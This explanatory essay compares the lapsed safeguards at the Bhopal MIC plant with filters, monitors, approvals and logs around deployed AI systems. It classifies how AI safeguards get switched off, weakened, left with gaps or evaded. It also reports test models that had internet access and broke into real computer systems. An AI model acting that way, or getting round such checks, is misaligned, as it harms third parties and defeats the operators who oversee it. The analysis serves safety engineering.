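# Bhopal's disabled safety systems and the switching off of safeguards on deployed AI systems

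## What counts as a safeguard, and in what ways can one be lost?

On the night of 2 December 1984, a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and very toxic liquid whose vapour stays close to the ground. The gas reportedly killed close to 3,800 people almost at once, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). The plant, owned by Union Carbide India Limited, had a refrigeration unit to keep the tank cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping vapour and a flare tower to burn it, but none of them was in service that night. The high-temperature alarm could not give warning because the tank was already warmer than the alarm's trigger point before the accident began.

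Organisations that run AI systems also put protections around them, such as programs that block dangerous requests, records of what the systems did, and people who must approve certain actions. Some of these cost money or get in the way of legitimate work. Does the way the Bhopal plant lost its protections predict how organisations will treat AI filters and monitoring that they find expensive or annoying? "The safety systems were off" is too vague to answer this question, because it covers several different events.

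A safeguard is equipment, software or a procedure meant to prevent a harmful event or limit its damage. The operator is the organisation that runs the plant or the AI system, not the plant workers or staff at the controls.

### Layers of protection

Chemical engineers use multiple safeguards, which they call protection layers. *Protection Layer*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), defines a layer as a device, system or human action that makes a specific loss less likely or less severe. A worker sounding a siren can be a layer in the same sense as a valve.

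Layers of protection act at different stages of an accident. At Bhopal, refrigeration was supposed to prevent one by keeping the MIC near 0 °C, where it reacts slowly with any water that gets in. Gauges and alarms were for detection. The scrubber, flare and water sprays were meant to contain a release, and the siren and emergency plan to protect people outside the plant. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *It Happened 40 Years Ago*, call refrigeration a preventive safeguard and the scrubber and flare mitigative ones, which act only once something has gone wrong in the tank. *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers*, from the industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), also has a category for inherent safety, which means removing or reducing the hazard. At Bhopal, the obvious example would have been storing less MIC.

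If three layers of protection each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand, but only if their failures are independent. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines an independent layer as one that can stop the accident whatever set it off and whatever the other layers do. The layer must also be functional, reliable and sound, and somebody must validate, maintain and audit it. The last two requirements, access security and management of change, concern people more than hardware. Access security limits who can alter the layer. Management of change requires someone to review any change to equipment, staffing or settings, and approve its effect on safety, before the change is made.

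Suppose instead that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a cause that also makes the neighbouring layer fail. Engineers call that fraction the beta factor, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) draws on it in examining whether the checks on AI agents' actions fail independently. Two layers that each fail one time in ten will then fail together about 2.6 times in a hundred, rather than the once expected if their failures were independent. AI safeguards do share causes of failure. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that the monitors placed in front of a model tend to miss the same harmful requests that the model answers. The shared cause can also be an organisation. A refrigeration unit and a flare may have no parts in common and still go out of service under the same managers, and the National Research Council treats flaws in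 management as a root cause at Bhopal.

Some safeguards act automatically, and others need a person to activate them. HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, the British safety regulator's summary of the accident, describes both kinds. The tank's relief valve lifted automatically. Plant workers had to start the scrubber, and when they tried, it was not in operational mode. They also had to decide whether to sound the siren, and they hesitated. An automatic safeguard avoids that hesitation, but it still depends on the people who maintained it and chose its trigger. It also doesn't protect everybody. A relief valve is meant to keep a tank from bursting, and this one opened towards a scrubber and a flare that were out of action.

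### The safeguards around a deployed AI model

The developer trains the model, the deployer uses it in its own product or work, and the user types the request. One company can be both developer and deployer. Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, and developers' own plans support this. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed filters, offline monitoring, access controls and rapid response to new attacks, all outside the model.

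Account checks come first and determine who may use which model. They can also determine which safeguards apply. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners with fewer. But when a US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from both models, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

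The next safeguard is the input filter, a separate program that scores the request and acts if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones, which are called false refusals. For their experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weights filter that sends a score to the deployer's application, which then allows the request, blocks it, logs it or passes it to a person.

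Then the request reaches the model, which may decline because it was trained to. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, calls this training the first line of defence against misuse but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The paper also describes separate filters as standard for the most capable models.

An output filter checks the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues built one that reads the answer in batches while the model is still writing, alongside the question, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. Responses vary when a filter flags something. With Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company can also give the model extra instructions to steer its reply, or stop the reply altogether.

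If the model works as an agent that runs programs or changes files, limits on its tools and permissions restrict which commands it may run and which networks it can reach. The next safeguard is human approval, which requires a person to agree before the model takes a consequential step. Logs record what happened, and software or staff later review them for misuse and can close the account responsible. Logging and review usually come too late to stop the request in question, but without them the operator may never learn that the earlier safeguards failed.

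For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, control divides roughly like this:

| Safeguard | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Decides who gets which model | Decides who may use its product | No control |
| Input filter | Sets its own filter | Can add and tune another | No control |
| Trained refusals | Can retrain the model | Can influence by instructions | Can influence by wording |
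| Output filter | Sets its own filter | Can add and tune another | No control |
| Tool and permission limits | Supplies defaults | Sets them | Can often widen them |
| Human approval | Supplies defaults | Chooses which actions need it | Can often waive it |
| Logging | Controls its own records | Controls its own records | Little control |
| Later review | Reviews its own records | Reviews its own records | No control |

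Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can retrain it to stop refusing and can leave out every filter. Even with a hosted model, some safeguards are only promises from the deployer. Anthropic requires companies that build health, legal or financial products on Claude to tell their users that AI does not replace licensed professional advice. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* notes that enforcement depends on Anthropic's own monitoring of those companies.

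### Five ways to lose a safeguard

*Bhopal gas tragedy* (Kok, Choong and colleagues, 2019) includes a drawing of the plant's protections labelled with their faults: "not installed", "readings ignored", "switched off", "in maintenance", "not tall enough". These faults have different remedies, and AI safeguards fail in similarly varied ways.

A safeguard is *switched off* when it would work but somebody has stopped it, as happened with the refrigeration at Bhopal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an AI example, in which a model runs without its cybersecurity filters so that testers can measure its capabilities. If the system keeps running while the safeguard is off, switching it off is a bypass.

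A safeguard is *weakened by a setting* when it still runs but its threshold or mode no longer suits the danger. Bloch and Vaughen note that the Bhopal alarm was still set to trigger at 11 °C when the unrefrigerated tank was at 15 to 20 °C. The loss of refrigeration was enough to make the alarm useless, without any change to the alarm itself. A deployer gets a similar result by setting a filter to only log requests it used to block.

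A safeguard has a *coverage gap* when it works elsewhere but was never connected to one route into or out of the system. Bhopal's water curtain was not tall enough, according to Kok and colleagues' diagram. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and talked with its models.

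A safeguard can decay when nobody maintains it. The Bhopal flare was out of service because its piping had corroded. A filter that nobody updates also weakens, even if its code stays the same, because attackers learn how to get past it. Cunningham and colleagues went back to their company's previous generation of filters and found two families of attack that got past them. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* include regular updates.

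*Working but ignored.* The safeguard gives a warning and nobody acts on it. The example from the Bhopal plant is "readings ignored", though this is arguable, because HSE records that the pressure a worker noticed at 11 p.m. was above normal but still within the tank's working range. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers in some cases dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the company kept using flawed environments for longer than it should have.

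A single case can fit more than one category. On the contractor platforms, a software flag intended only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging. This was switching off for whoever wrote the flag, but a coverage gap for everyone who believed the filters ran everywhere. Losing the logging also hid the loss of the filter, because flagged conversations never reached a reviewer and nobody could find them later without going back to the raw transcripts.

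### Relaxing a safeguard and losing one

None of these five ways of losing a safeguard is wrong in itself. Safeguards do harm as well as good, and loosening one is sometimes the right decision. The important question for any comparison with Bhopal is whether somebody competent considered the consequences first. A proper review covers what danger the safeguard was meant to prevent, whether that danger is still present, what compensating measure will replace the safeguard and, if the change is temporary, when the safeguard will be restored.

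Anthropic's biology filter is a fairly good example of the reviewed kind. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results, and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, over the following weeks, staff rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, retrained the filter, and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research questions. In testing, the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. A review can still miss problems, and outsiders cannot fully check this one because Anthropic published the drop in diversions but no figure for harmful requests that the new filter misses.

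The motive for a change does not show which kind of change it is. Anthropic had commercial reasons to relax its filters, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company whose users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Saving money does not have to weaken a safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues replaced an expensive filter with one that needed a fortieth of the computing power, but first had people attack the new system for more than 1,700 hours.

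The loss of a safeguard can be unassessed even if no harm is found. When Anthropic finally searched the contractor conversations, staff found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company's February 2026 risk report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, so no one had weighed the danger and accepted it.

Harder cases combine the two. Anthropic deliberately removed the cybersecurity filters from its test models, for a sensible reason. The sealed test environment was supposed to make this safe, and Anthropic later admitted that it had largely relied on that single layer. But nobody had adequately checked that environment. An outside evaluator's environment was misconfigured, the models had internet access, and they broke into real computer systems.

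The refrigeration at Bhopal raises the same difficulty. HSE classes its removal as a plant modification, which calls for a formal hazard study. The tank still held tons of MIC, but the plant was not making any at the time, and Bloch and Vaughen describe it as already being decommissioned, so cooling may have looked like a needless expense. They conclude that safeguards have to work until all the hazards are gone.

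## Which safeguards were out of action at Bhopal, and how did each come to be so?

The remaining hazard at Bhopal in December 1984 was a tank of about 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, which had stood there for six weeks since the plant stopped making it. Only the flare was off for maintenance, although people often say that about the safety systems in general. The refrigeration had been off for months, and the scrubber was idle because production had ended.

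### Methyl isocyanate and the equipment around it

The plant made carbaryl, an insecticide sold as Sevin. Workers first made MIC from phosgene and monomethylamine, separated it from the solvent chloroform in a distillation column, and stored it. They later reacted it with alpha-naphthol to make carbaryl.

MIC boils at 39 °C, so it evaporates easily in a hot climate. It reacts with water to form methylamine and carbon dioxide, releasing heat that speeds up the reaction. MIC molecules can also bond with one another, which releases more heat, and rust speeds this up. The National Research Council gives the proper storage temperature as −10 to 0 °C. Cold slows both reactions, giving staff time to notice and deal with contamination. The designers chose a water-free coolant so that a leak in the cooler could not start the reaction with water.

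The plant had three 57-cubic-metre steel storage tanks under a mound and a concrete deck. Tanks 610 and 611 held MIC, and tank 619 was a spare. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a chemical engineering journal's summary of Union Carbide's own investigation, describes most of the equipment around them. *Methyl Isocyanate Storage Tank Temperature Runaway*, a later summary from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), explains the purpose of the water jets.

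| Safeguard | Purpose | What it needed in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0 °C | Refrigerant, and a pump to circulate the MIC through the cooler |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction when the tank passed 11 °C | A tank that was normally colder than 11 °C |
| Spare tank | Take contaminated MIC and give a reaction more room | Empty space and a way to move the MIC there |
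| Scrubber | Neutralise MIC vapour with caustic soda | Caustic soda of the right strength, kept circulating |
| Flare | Burn gas from the tanks or the scrubber | An unbroken pipe and a lit pilot flame |
| Water jets | Knock down vapour from leaks near the ground | Good water pressure and a low leak |
| Public siren | Warn people outside the plant | Somebody to sound it and leave it on |

The scrubber and the flare were less suited to a runaway reaction than they appear in the table. The tank's pressure controller could send vapour to the scrubber automatically, but it could not start the pumps that circulated the caustic soda. The flare was mainly for burning waste gas from other parts of the plant, which may be why, as HSE observes, nobody recognised it as critical to protection.

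### Leaking pumps and what the plant did about them

The loss of several safeguards goes back to the plant's first years. The engineer Kenneth Bloch's account in *Rethinking Bhopal* starts with construction, when the builders saved money by using carbon steel for the pipes and valves that carried MIC vapour. The design standard ruled out carbon steel for equipment in contact with MIC because the steel rusts. Using it was tolerable as long as a constant flow of nitrogen from the tanks through the vent pipes kept air out.

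Each tank had a transfer pump, which sent MIC to the insecticide unit, and a circulation pump, which sent it through the cooler. By Bloch's figures, each pump leaked at its seals about once every 24 days. The recommended limit for a working day's exposure to MIC is 0.02 parts per million, compared with 10 for hydrogen sulphide. Staff stopped using the transfer pumps and pushed the MIC out with nitrogen instead. To do this, they closed the valve between the tank and the vent pipe, raised the tank to about 1 bar above atmospheric pressure, and opened the outlet. *Learning from Bhopal*, by Bloch and Jung, calls this an inherently safer alternative because it spared workers the leaks from the transfer pumps.

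With the vent valves closed, nitrogen no longer reached the vent pipes. Air got in through the scrubber, and the pipes rusted. The rust turned MIC vapour into a solid called trimer, which narrowed the pipes and kept valves from closing properly. Pressure then built up in the distillation column. Staff ran the column hotter to compensate, and more chloroform came through with the MIC. They also connected the clogged vent pipe to the pipe that served the tanks' relief valves, which helped until that pipe clogged too.

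Staff began flushing the pipes with water because it dissolves trimer. The system had no connections for this, so they unscrewed pressure gauges and attached hoses. Workers were now routinely putting water into MIC piping, although the plant's designers had kept water out of the cooling system. Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, links the nitrogen workaround to more than one possible cause of the disaster.

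The circulation pumps probably had the same weakness as the transfer pumps, and no workaround could replace them. If a circulation pump stopped, the cooling stopped too, the tank warmed past 11 °C, and the alarm came on and stayed on, whether or not anything was wrong with the MIC. The route to the spare tank also ran through that pump, so these layers of protection were never independent in the engineering sense. AIChE's *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* uses the plant as its example of how one failed pump can defeat several layers of protection.

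Bloch estimated how often a large release could be expected, using a method for scoring layers of protection that dates from 2001. A circulation pump failed at least once a year and most of the other safeguards earned no credit, so the predicted frequency was about once in ten years. Bloch suggests that a company today might require a frequency nearer to once in ten million years. As Bloch admits, the calculation benefits from hindsight, and such analyses were not routine in 1984.

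### How each safeguard was lost

The date of the refrigeration shutdown is the hardest to establish. Union Carbide's investigators put it in June 1984, and most later accounts follow them. According to a diagram that Macleod reproduces from a campaign website, the company shut the system down to save money and shipped the refrigerant to other plants. Bloch and Jung give a much earlier date, 12 January 1982. Three days before, a new ceramic seal on a circulation pump had shattered, and the escaping MIC had put about 25 workers in hospital. The plant then formally declared that it was shutting the refrigeration down, and in 1983 and 1984 it rewrote its safety manuals to describe working without it. In Bloch's later account, however, the cooling was in use during October 1984.

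The plant may have run both with and without cooling from 1982 until June 1984, when it lost its refrigerant and could no longer cool the MIC, but that would not explain the October cooling. No one disputes that the system contained no refrigerant in December. According to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014), the plant had gone at least six months without cooling and had done nothing to compensate. Union Carbide's similar plant at Institute, West Virginia, always kept its MIC at or below 5 °C.

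Shutting off the refrigeration also put the temperature alarm out of action. Bloch and Jung write that without cooling, the tank could reach 40 °C, far above the alarm's trigger point. Union Carbide and IChemE say the alarm was disconnected, while Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024) describes it as permanently sounding. The French ministry's account is consistent with both, saying that the plant disconnected the alarms because they rang all the time. The control room also had a temperature gauge, but its scale stopped at 25 °C, and Bloch and Jung argue that staff could not trust it.

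The spare tank was in working order, but a pump failure had cut off the usual route to it. Production had stopped earlier in the year, and on 7 October staff restarted it for a last run, to use up raw materials before the plant was due to close for good at the end of December. According to Bloch, they had got only one circulation pump working, the one on tank 610, and its seal leaked on 19 October. They isolated the pump, which left them unable to mix or sample the tank's contents, or to move them to the spare tank through the usual pipe, but they kept filling tank 610 until 22 October. The spare tank was empty or nearly so; the French ministry reports that it held one tonne of MIC.

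Tank 610 was overfilled and contaminated by then. It was designed to be no more than half full, but it was 70% full by Union Carbide's figures and over 80% by Macleod's. The column had been running hot, so the last batch of MIC contained 12 to 16% chloroform, when the limit was 0.5%. MIC outside the specification belonged in the spare tank, but this batch went into 610. The chloroform mattered later because in a hot tank it breaks down into substances that corrode steel, and the dissolved iron speeds up MIC's reactions.

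On 23 October staff shut down the production unit and put the scrubber's circulation pump on standby, which meant somebody had to start it by hand. They also stopped checking the strength of the caustic soda. The scrubber normally handled vapour from production, which had now stopped. It did not need repair.

The flare was out of action because staff had removed a corroded section of the pipe leading to it from the scrubber and had not replaced it. Union Carbide could not establish when they removed it. The French ministry dates the removal to a few days before the accident and HSE to about three months before, so it is unclear whether the flare had been out of action for days or months.

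The water jets had been too low for this kind of leak from the start, and nobody had switched them off. It is less clear what happened to the siren. T. R. Chouhan, whose book on the plant was cited in Loss Prevention Bulletin in 2024, wrote that the public alarm had been altered so that only people inside the factory could hear it.

The 1985 summary in Loss Prevention Bulletin says that features went out of use between June and December "without recognising that a hazard remained" after production stopped. This general explanation fits the scrubber well but the refrigeration badly. If the June date is right, the refrigerant was already gone when the plant made and stored a full tank of MIC in October, and the end of production cannot explain the decision to run the process without that safeguard.

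Leaving the MIC standing for six weeks was also unplanned. Staff meant to turn it into insecticide straight away, but the assassination of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, on 31 October led to unrest and a curfew that interrupted work until the end of November.

### The night of 2 to 3 December

On 30 November staff tried to pressurise tank 610 with nitrogen so they could start emptying it, but the pressure did not rise. They tried again on 1 December and failed. Nitrogen was flowing in and the rupture disc, a seal beneath the relief valve, was intact, so the gas was probably escaping through a vent valve that no longer closed.

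At 10.20 p.m. on 2 December the absolute pressure in the tank was 1.1 bar (atmospheric pressure is about 1 bar). The shift changed at 10.45. At 11 p.m. the pressure was 1.7 bar, which a worker in the control room took to be normal. The limits were wide, 1.1 to 2.7 bar, because the plant moved MIC by pressurising its tanks. In the original design the pressure stayed close to atmospheric, and 1.7 bar would have stood out. The rise within 40 minutes should have caused concern, especially in a tank that had failed to hold pressure for two days, but it is not clear that the new shift knew the earlier reading. There was no high-pressure alarm. Around the same time workers reported a small MIC leak but could not find its source.

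By 12.15 a.m. the pressure in the tank had reached 3.1 bar. The relief valve opened at 3.8 bar, and the gauge soon read 4.8, the top of its scale. A supervisor ran out to the tank, felt heat coming from it, and heard rumbling and the screech of the valve.

The supervisor started the scrubber pumps, but the flow meter showed no flow. Union Carbide's investigators later thought that caustic soda did circulate, and the National Research Council notes that the liquid was warm the next morning, a sign that some MIC had reacted with it. So the scrubber was idle when the emergency began but probably neutralized a little MIC during it.

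Because the pipe to the flare was missing, the gas escaped from the top of the scrubber, about 30 metres up. Staff aimed water jets at it, but these reached only about 10 metres, according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development. Union Carbide attributed this to low water pressure that night and found that the jets worked when tested afterwards. Workers also sprayed the mound over the tank and saw steam rise from it.

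The accounts of the alarms are hard to reconcile, partly because there were two alarms. The French ministry reports that the plant's alarm sounded at 12.30 and the public siren at about 2.30, after the gas had escaped. According to Union Carbide's timetable, a worker sounded the toxic gas alarm at around 1 a.m. According to the anniversary issue of Loss Prevention Bulletin, the public alarm sounded and somebody then silenced it. The police recorded their first calls at about 2 a.m.

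The relief valve closed between 1.30 and 2.30 a.m. The tank had survived, although investigators calculated that its temperature must have passed 200 °C and its pressure must have averaged 13.4 bar while the valve was open. It still held about 12.5 tonnes of residue. Loss Prevention Bulletin therefore estimated in 2024 that 28 to 30 tons of chemicals escaped. The more familiar figure of 40 tons is close to the tank's total contents before the leak.

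### Where did the water come from?

Somewhere between half a tonne and a tonne of water got into tank 610. Nobody has established how, and there are three main accounts.

The first explanation is that the water came from pipe washing. On the evening of 2 December, a worker was flushing clogged pipes near some filters on a supervisor's orders. The procedure required a slip blind, a metal plate that blocks the pipe, but there wasn't one. On this account, the water backed up through leaking valves into a shared vent pipe and flowed to the tank. The Indian government's scientists adopted this explanation after the inquiry described in *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985). Prosecutors also relied on it in *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others*, the criminal case that the Court of Chief Judicial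 Magistrate Bhopal decided in 2010.

The water's route is hard to explain, because it had to climb 7 metres and travel about 150 metres at low pressure, past valves that should have been shut. Investigators who drilled into the lowest point of the vent pipe two months later found it dry. Macleod replies that nobody knows which valves were open, and that the hot gas could have cleared the water from the pipe.

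Union Carbide favours sabotage as the explanation for how water entered the tank. In March 1985 the company still accepted that this could have happened by accident or on purpose. Its consultant Kalelkar (1988) argued in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* that, "with virtual certainty", somebody had connected a hose directly to the tank, and concluded that a disgruntled worker had done it deliberately. The evidence was circumstantial: a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and altered log sheets. Everyone on shift that night disputes his conclusion.

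In Bloch's own account, from a book published in 2016, the water also came through a hose, but by accident. Trimer had stuck the vent valve on tank 610 open, and the valve had to close before staff could empty the tank. A supervisor gave a temporary worker from a battery factory a sketch showing how to wash the valve. The worker closed a second valve to protect the tank, unscrewed the pressure gauge and attached a hose in its place. But trimer had clogged the second valve as well, so it felt shut when it wasn't. The water dissolved the plug and drained into the tank.

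This seems the best of the three explanations. The route is short, it explains the missing gauge, and workers at the plant routinely unscrewed gauges to attach hoses. It also explains why workers would have been at that valve that night, since the tank would not hold pressure. Macleod (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2024) finds it convincing but thinks the exact route may never be known. The explanation is a reconstruction made decades later, and there are other candidates, including a worker connecting water after mistaking it for nitrogen and contaminants seeping in slowly over the six weeks.

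Better evidence would have been available in December 1984, but Indian authorities took control of the site and kept the company's investigators from the workers for more than a year. Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster* quotes the leader of Union Carbide's team complaining that it could not interview people promptly. A state judicial inquiry closed after a year without reporting. Both sides also had a great deal of money at stake. The sabotage explanation helped the company because it could argue that no safety system can withstand a deliberate attack. The government was seeking compensation from the American parent, and a finding that blamed local staff might have reduced it.

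The company's and the government's investigations agreed about the safeguards, which gives their findings some weight. Both found that water had reacted with MIC in tank 610, that no slip blind was in place during the washing, and that the tank's alarms were not working. Both also found the refrigeration system empty, the flare inoperable, the scrubber idle and the water curtain ineffective. These findings don't depend on who let the water in. The refrigeration and the alarms were meant to deal with contamination from any source.

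### How many people died?

The lowest death tolls include only people who died at once or soon afterwards. HSE gives about 2,000, IChemE an official minimum of 2,153, and the French ministry 2,259.

Some official totals include later deaths. The state government of Madhya Pradesh has confirmed 3,787 deaths. The Supreme Court of India's *Keshub Mahindra vs. State of Madhya Pradesh* (1996) gives 3,828, and the criminal charges decided in 2010 used the same number as a minimum. The National Research Council's figure of nearly 3,800 immediate deaths appears to be one of these totals, wrongly applied to the first night alone.

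An affidavit that the Indian government filed with the Supreme Court in 2006 gives a much higher official figure of 15,248 people killed and 554,895 injured as a direct result of the gas. Unofficial estimates go higher still. *Justice denied*, a report on the 2010 verdict in the Indian magazine Frontline, gives a death toll of at least 20,000, and the French ministry found estimates from 5,000 to 25,000. The figures differ partly because sources kept counting for different lengths of time after the accident, and some attributed later deaths to the gas more readily than others. Part of the difference can never be resolved, because nobody knew how many people were living in the shanty town beside the plant.

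## Did cost-cutting cause the losses, and would working safeguards have stopped the gas?

Cost-cutting did a lot of damage at the Bhopal plant, but it explains the loss of staff and maintenance better than it explains the idle scrubber or the missing refrigeration, even though the usual account is that managers switched the safeguards off to save money. The other usual claim, that the safeguards would have stopped the gas, is weaker. Refrigeration would only have slowed the reaction, and the scrubber was too small for what came out of the tank.

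### A plant that was losing money

*Bhopal: Lessons for Technological Decision-Makers* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987) reports that demand for the plant's pesticides fell sharply after 1981, and that by late 1984 the plant was running at barely half its capacity. A former Union Carbide employee writes in *Bhopal: A Root Cause Analysis of the Deadliest Industrial Accident in History* (2014) that the pesticide cost four times as much to make there as in the United States. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development puts the deficit at $4 million a year. It also reports that the company first wanted to close the plant but kept it open after negotiations with the Indian government, which wanted to save the jobs. A cost-cutting programme followed in 1983, with layoffs, less maintenance and fewer inspections. The company eventually decided to close the plant by 31 December 1984.

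Keswani (2010), in *How $37.68 a day could have saved Bhopal*, quotes a confidential exchange from February 1984 between two executives at Union Carbide's Hong Kong office. They credited the cost-cutting programme, which included the loss of 335 jobs, with saving $1.25 million a year, and warned that more savings would be hard to find. Keswani, a Bhopal journalist, had published warnings about the plant in 1982. CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010), by a campaigner for the survivors, cites 1985 research that found that the number of manual workers fell from 850 to 642 in two years, and that crews in some dangerous operations were cut by as much as half. The two counts may cover different groups of staff, but both show large cuts.

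The cuts had a direct effect on the night of the accident. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin (2024), the procedure for washing pipes required maintenance workers to fit a slip blind, but the shift no longer had a maintenance crew. This is the clearest connection between the plant's budget and the water in the tank. Money may not be the whole explanation even here, because handling slip blinds was dangerous. A worker had died after a leak during the removal of one in December 1981.

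It is unclear how much of this came from the American parent. Eckerman and Børsen write in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters* (2018) that a new Indian manager had orders to save money and did so by cutting back on safety. Ayres and Rohatgi think the parent almost certainly pressed for smaller losses but probably didn't specify how to achieve them.

### Why did the plant stop cooling the MIC?

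Keswani says that leaving the refrigeration off saved $37.68 a day on Freon, the refrigerant, and that spending that sum on the night of the disaster could perhaps have saved several thousand lives. He reproduces two telexes in full and identifies the February document by date, but gives no source for this number. The figure is also odd because a refrigeration system recirculates its refrigerant, so a daily Freon bill would have to be for replacing what leaked.

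*The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, a business-school teaching case from 2002, puts the possible saving at a few hundred rupees of electricity a day. At the exchange rate of the time, about 11 rupees to the dollar, $37.68 was a little over 400 rupees. Both figures could therefore come from one earlier estimate of the saving on electricity, which was later misreported as a saving on Freon. A saving of roughly this size is believable, but $37.68 is too precise to trust.

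If the figure is right, the refrigeration cost less than $14,000 a year, about a third of one per cent of the plant's losses. Campaigners treat so small a sum as proof of callousness, but it could equally mean that money was not the main reason, since much bigger savings were available elsewhere. However, the research that CounterPunch cites found that the Indian company had announced an 18% energy saving in its annual report for 1983, and such savings usually come from many small items. Ayres and Rohatgi also thought the motive was to save electricity, though they qualified this with "apparently".

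The refrigeration may instead have been shut off because the circulation pumps were leaking. In February 2010 a defence witness told the Bhopal court that Warren Woomer, then the American works manager, had decided on 7 January 1982 to shut off the refrigeration and run it only intermittently. The witness relied on a technical instruction dated 12 January, which the prosecution had put in evidence. Intermittent running would help reconcile the 1982 shutdown date with the more familiar one of June 1984. The witness was appearing for Indian managers, who had an interest in blaming an American predecessor, but the instruction exists and its date fits the pump failures of that week.

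On this account, the plant gave up cooling at least partly to protect its workers, which the former employee calls ironic. In *Learning from Bhopal*, Bloch and Jung argue that the plant reduced the risk of small leaks, which hurt staff, but created a larger risk to everyone.

But the leaking seals did not force the plant to stop refrigeration. Union Carbide's auditors visited in May 1982 and recommended pumps with dual seals, along with water sprays to suppress any vapour from them. They did not object to the shutdown. Dual seals would have cost money at a plant that was losing it, so cost was probably a reason to go without cooling once the pumps had made it difficult.

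### The belief that the danger had passed

Cost-cutting is a poor explanation for why the scrubber was on standby. Staff put it on standby the day they shut down MIC production, apparently because they associated the hazard with production. An account quoted by CounterPunch says staff also routinely put out the flare's pilot light when the plant was not operating, however much MIC was in the tanks. According to the 2002 teaching case, the works manager, J. Mukund, thought an inactive factory no longer needed its safety systems. This is weak evidence, since the case dates the decision to autumn 1983, a year before the plant's last production run.

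The factory was also still partly in operation. By the Indian company's figures, tank 611 held 43 tonnes of MIC when production stopped, in addition to the 41 tonnes in tank 610. From 24 November the insecticide unit was running again and drawing MIC from tank 611.

Stopping production can even make stored MIC more dangerous. Union Carbide's safety experts gave this warning about the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, in September 1984. Tanks used for long-term storage get less attention and fewer samples, they wrote, so contamination could go unnoticed and lead to a runaway reaction. According to CounterPunch, the company made changes at Institute within a month but did nothing at Bhopal, where nobody analysed the contents of tank 610 after 19 October.

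The former employee suspects that different people took the safeguards out of service at different times, and that possibly nobody knew they were all out. If so, each person could have known that the MIC was dangerous and still assumed that the other safeguards would protect the plant.

### Would the refrigeration and the alarm have helped?

None of the four main safeguards (refrigeration, alarm, scrubber and flare) would have prevented the reaction. Only keeping the water out could have done that. Union Carbide's own brochure on MIC warned that a low temperature would not rule out a violent reaction after contamination, but would only delay it.

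Colder MIC could have given staff considerably more time. Ayres and Rohatgi report that the reaction in which MIC molecules bond with one another runs up to 200 times faster at 25 °C than at 0 °C. Tank 610 was at 15 to 20 °C, so cooling it would have slowed the reaction by less than that. At Union Carbide's Institute plant, the MIC was always below 5 °C. In March 1985 Jackson Browning, the company's vice-president for safety, said that the same contamination there would open the tank's relief valve after four or five hours if staff could not empty the tank. At Bhopal the valve opened in less than two hours, if Bloch and Jung are right that the water began to enter at about 10.45 p.m. Browning was defending a plant that the company soon restarted, so he may have overstated the time.

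Could the refrigeration have absorbed the heat? A rough calculation suggests not, once the reaction was well under way. Loss Prevention Bulletin's 1985 summary gives the unit's size as 30 tons, a measure of cooling power equal to about 105 kilowatts, and the amount of water as 450 to 900 kg. Each kilogram of water releases about 8.6 megajoules when it reacts with MIC, by Ayres and Rohatgi's figure. The total is then:

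- 450 kg × 8.6 MJ/kg ≈ 3.9 gigajoules, or about 10 hours of cooling at full power
- 900 kg × 8.6 MJ/kg ≈ 7.7 gigajoules, or about 20 hours

This leaves out the heat from MIC reacting with itself, which was probably greater. Cooling could have contained the reaction only while it was still slow.

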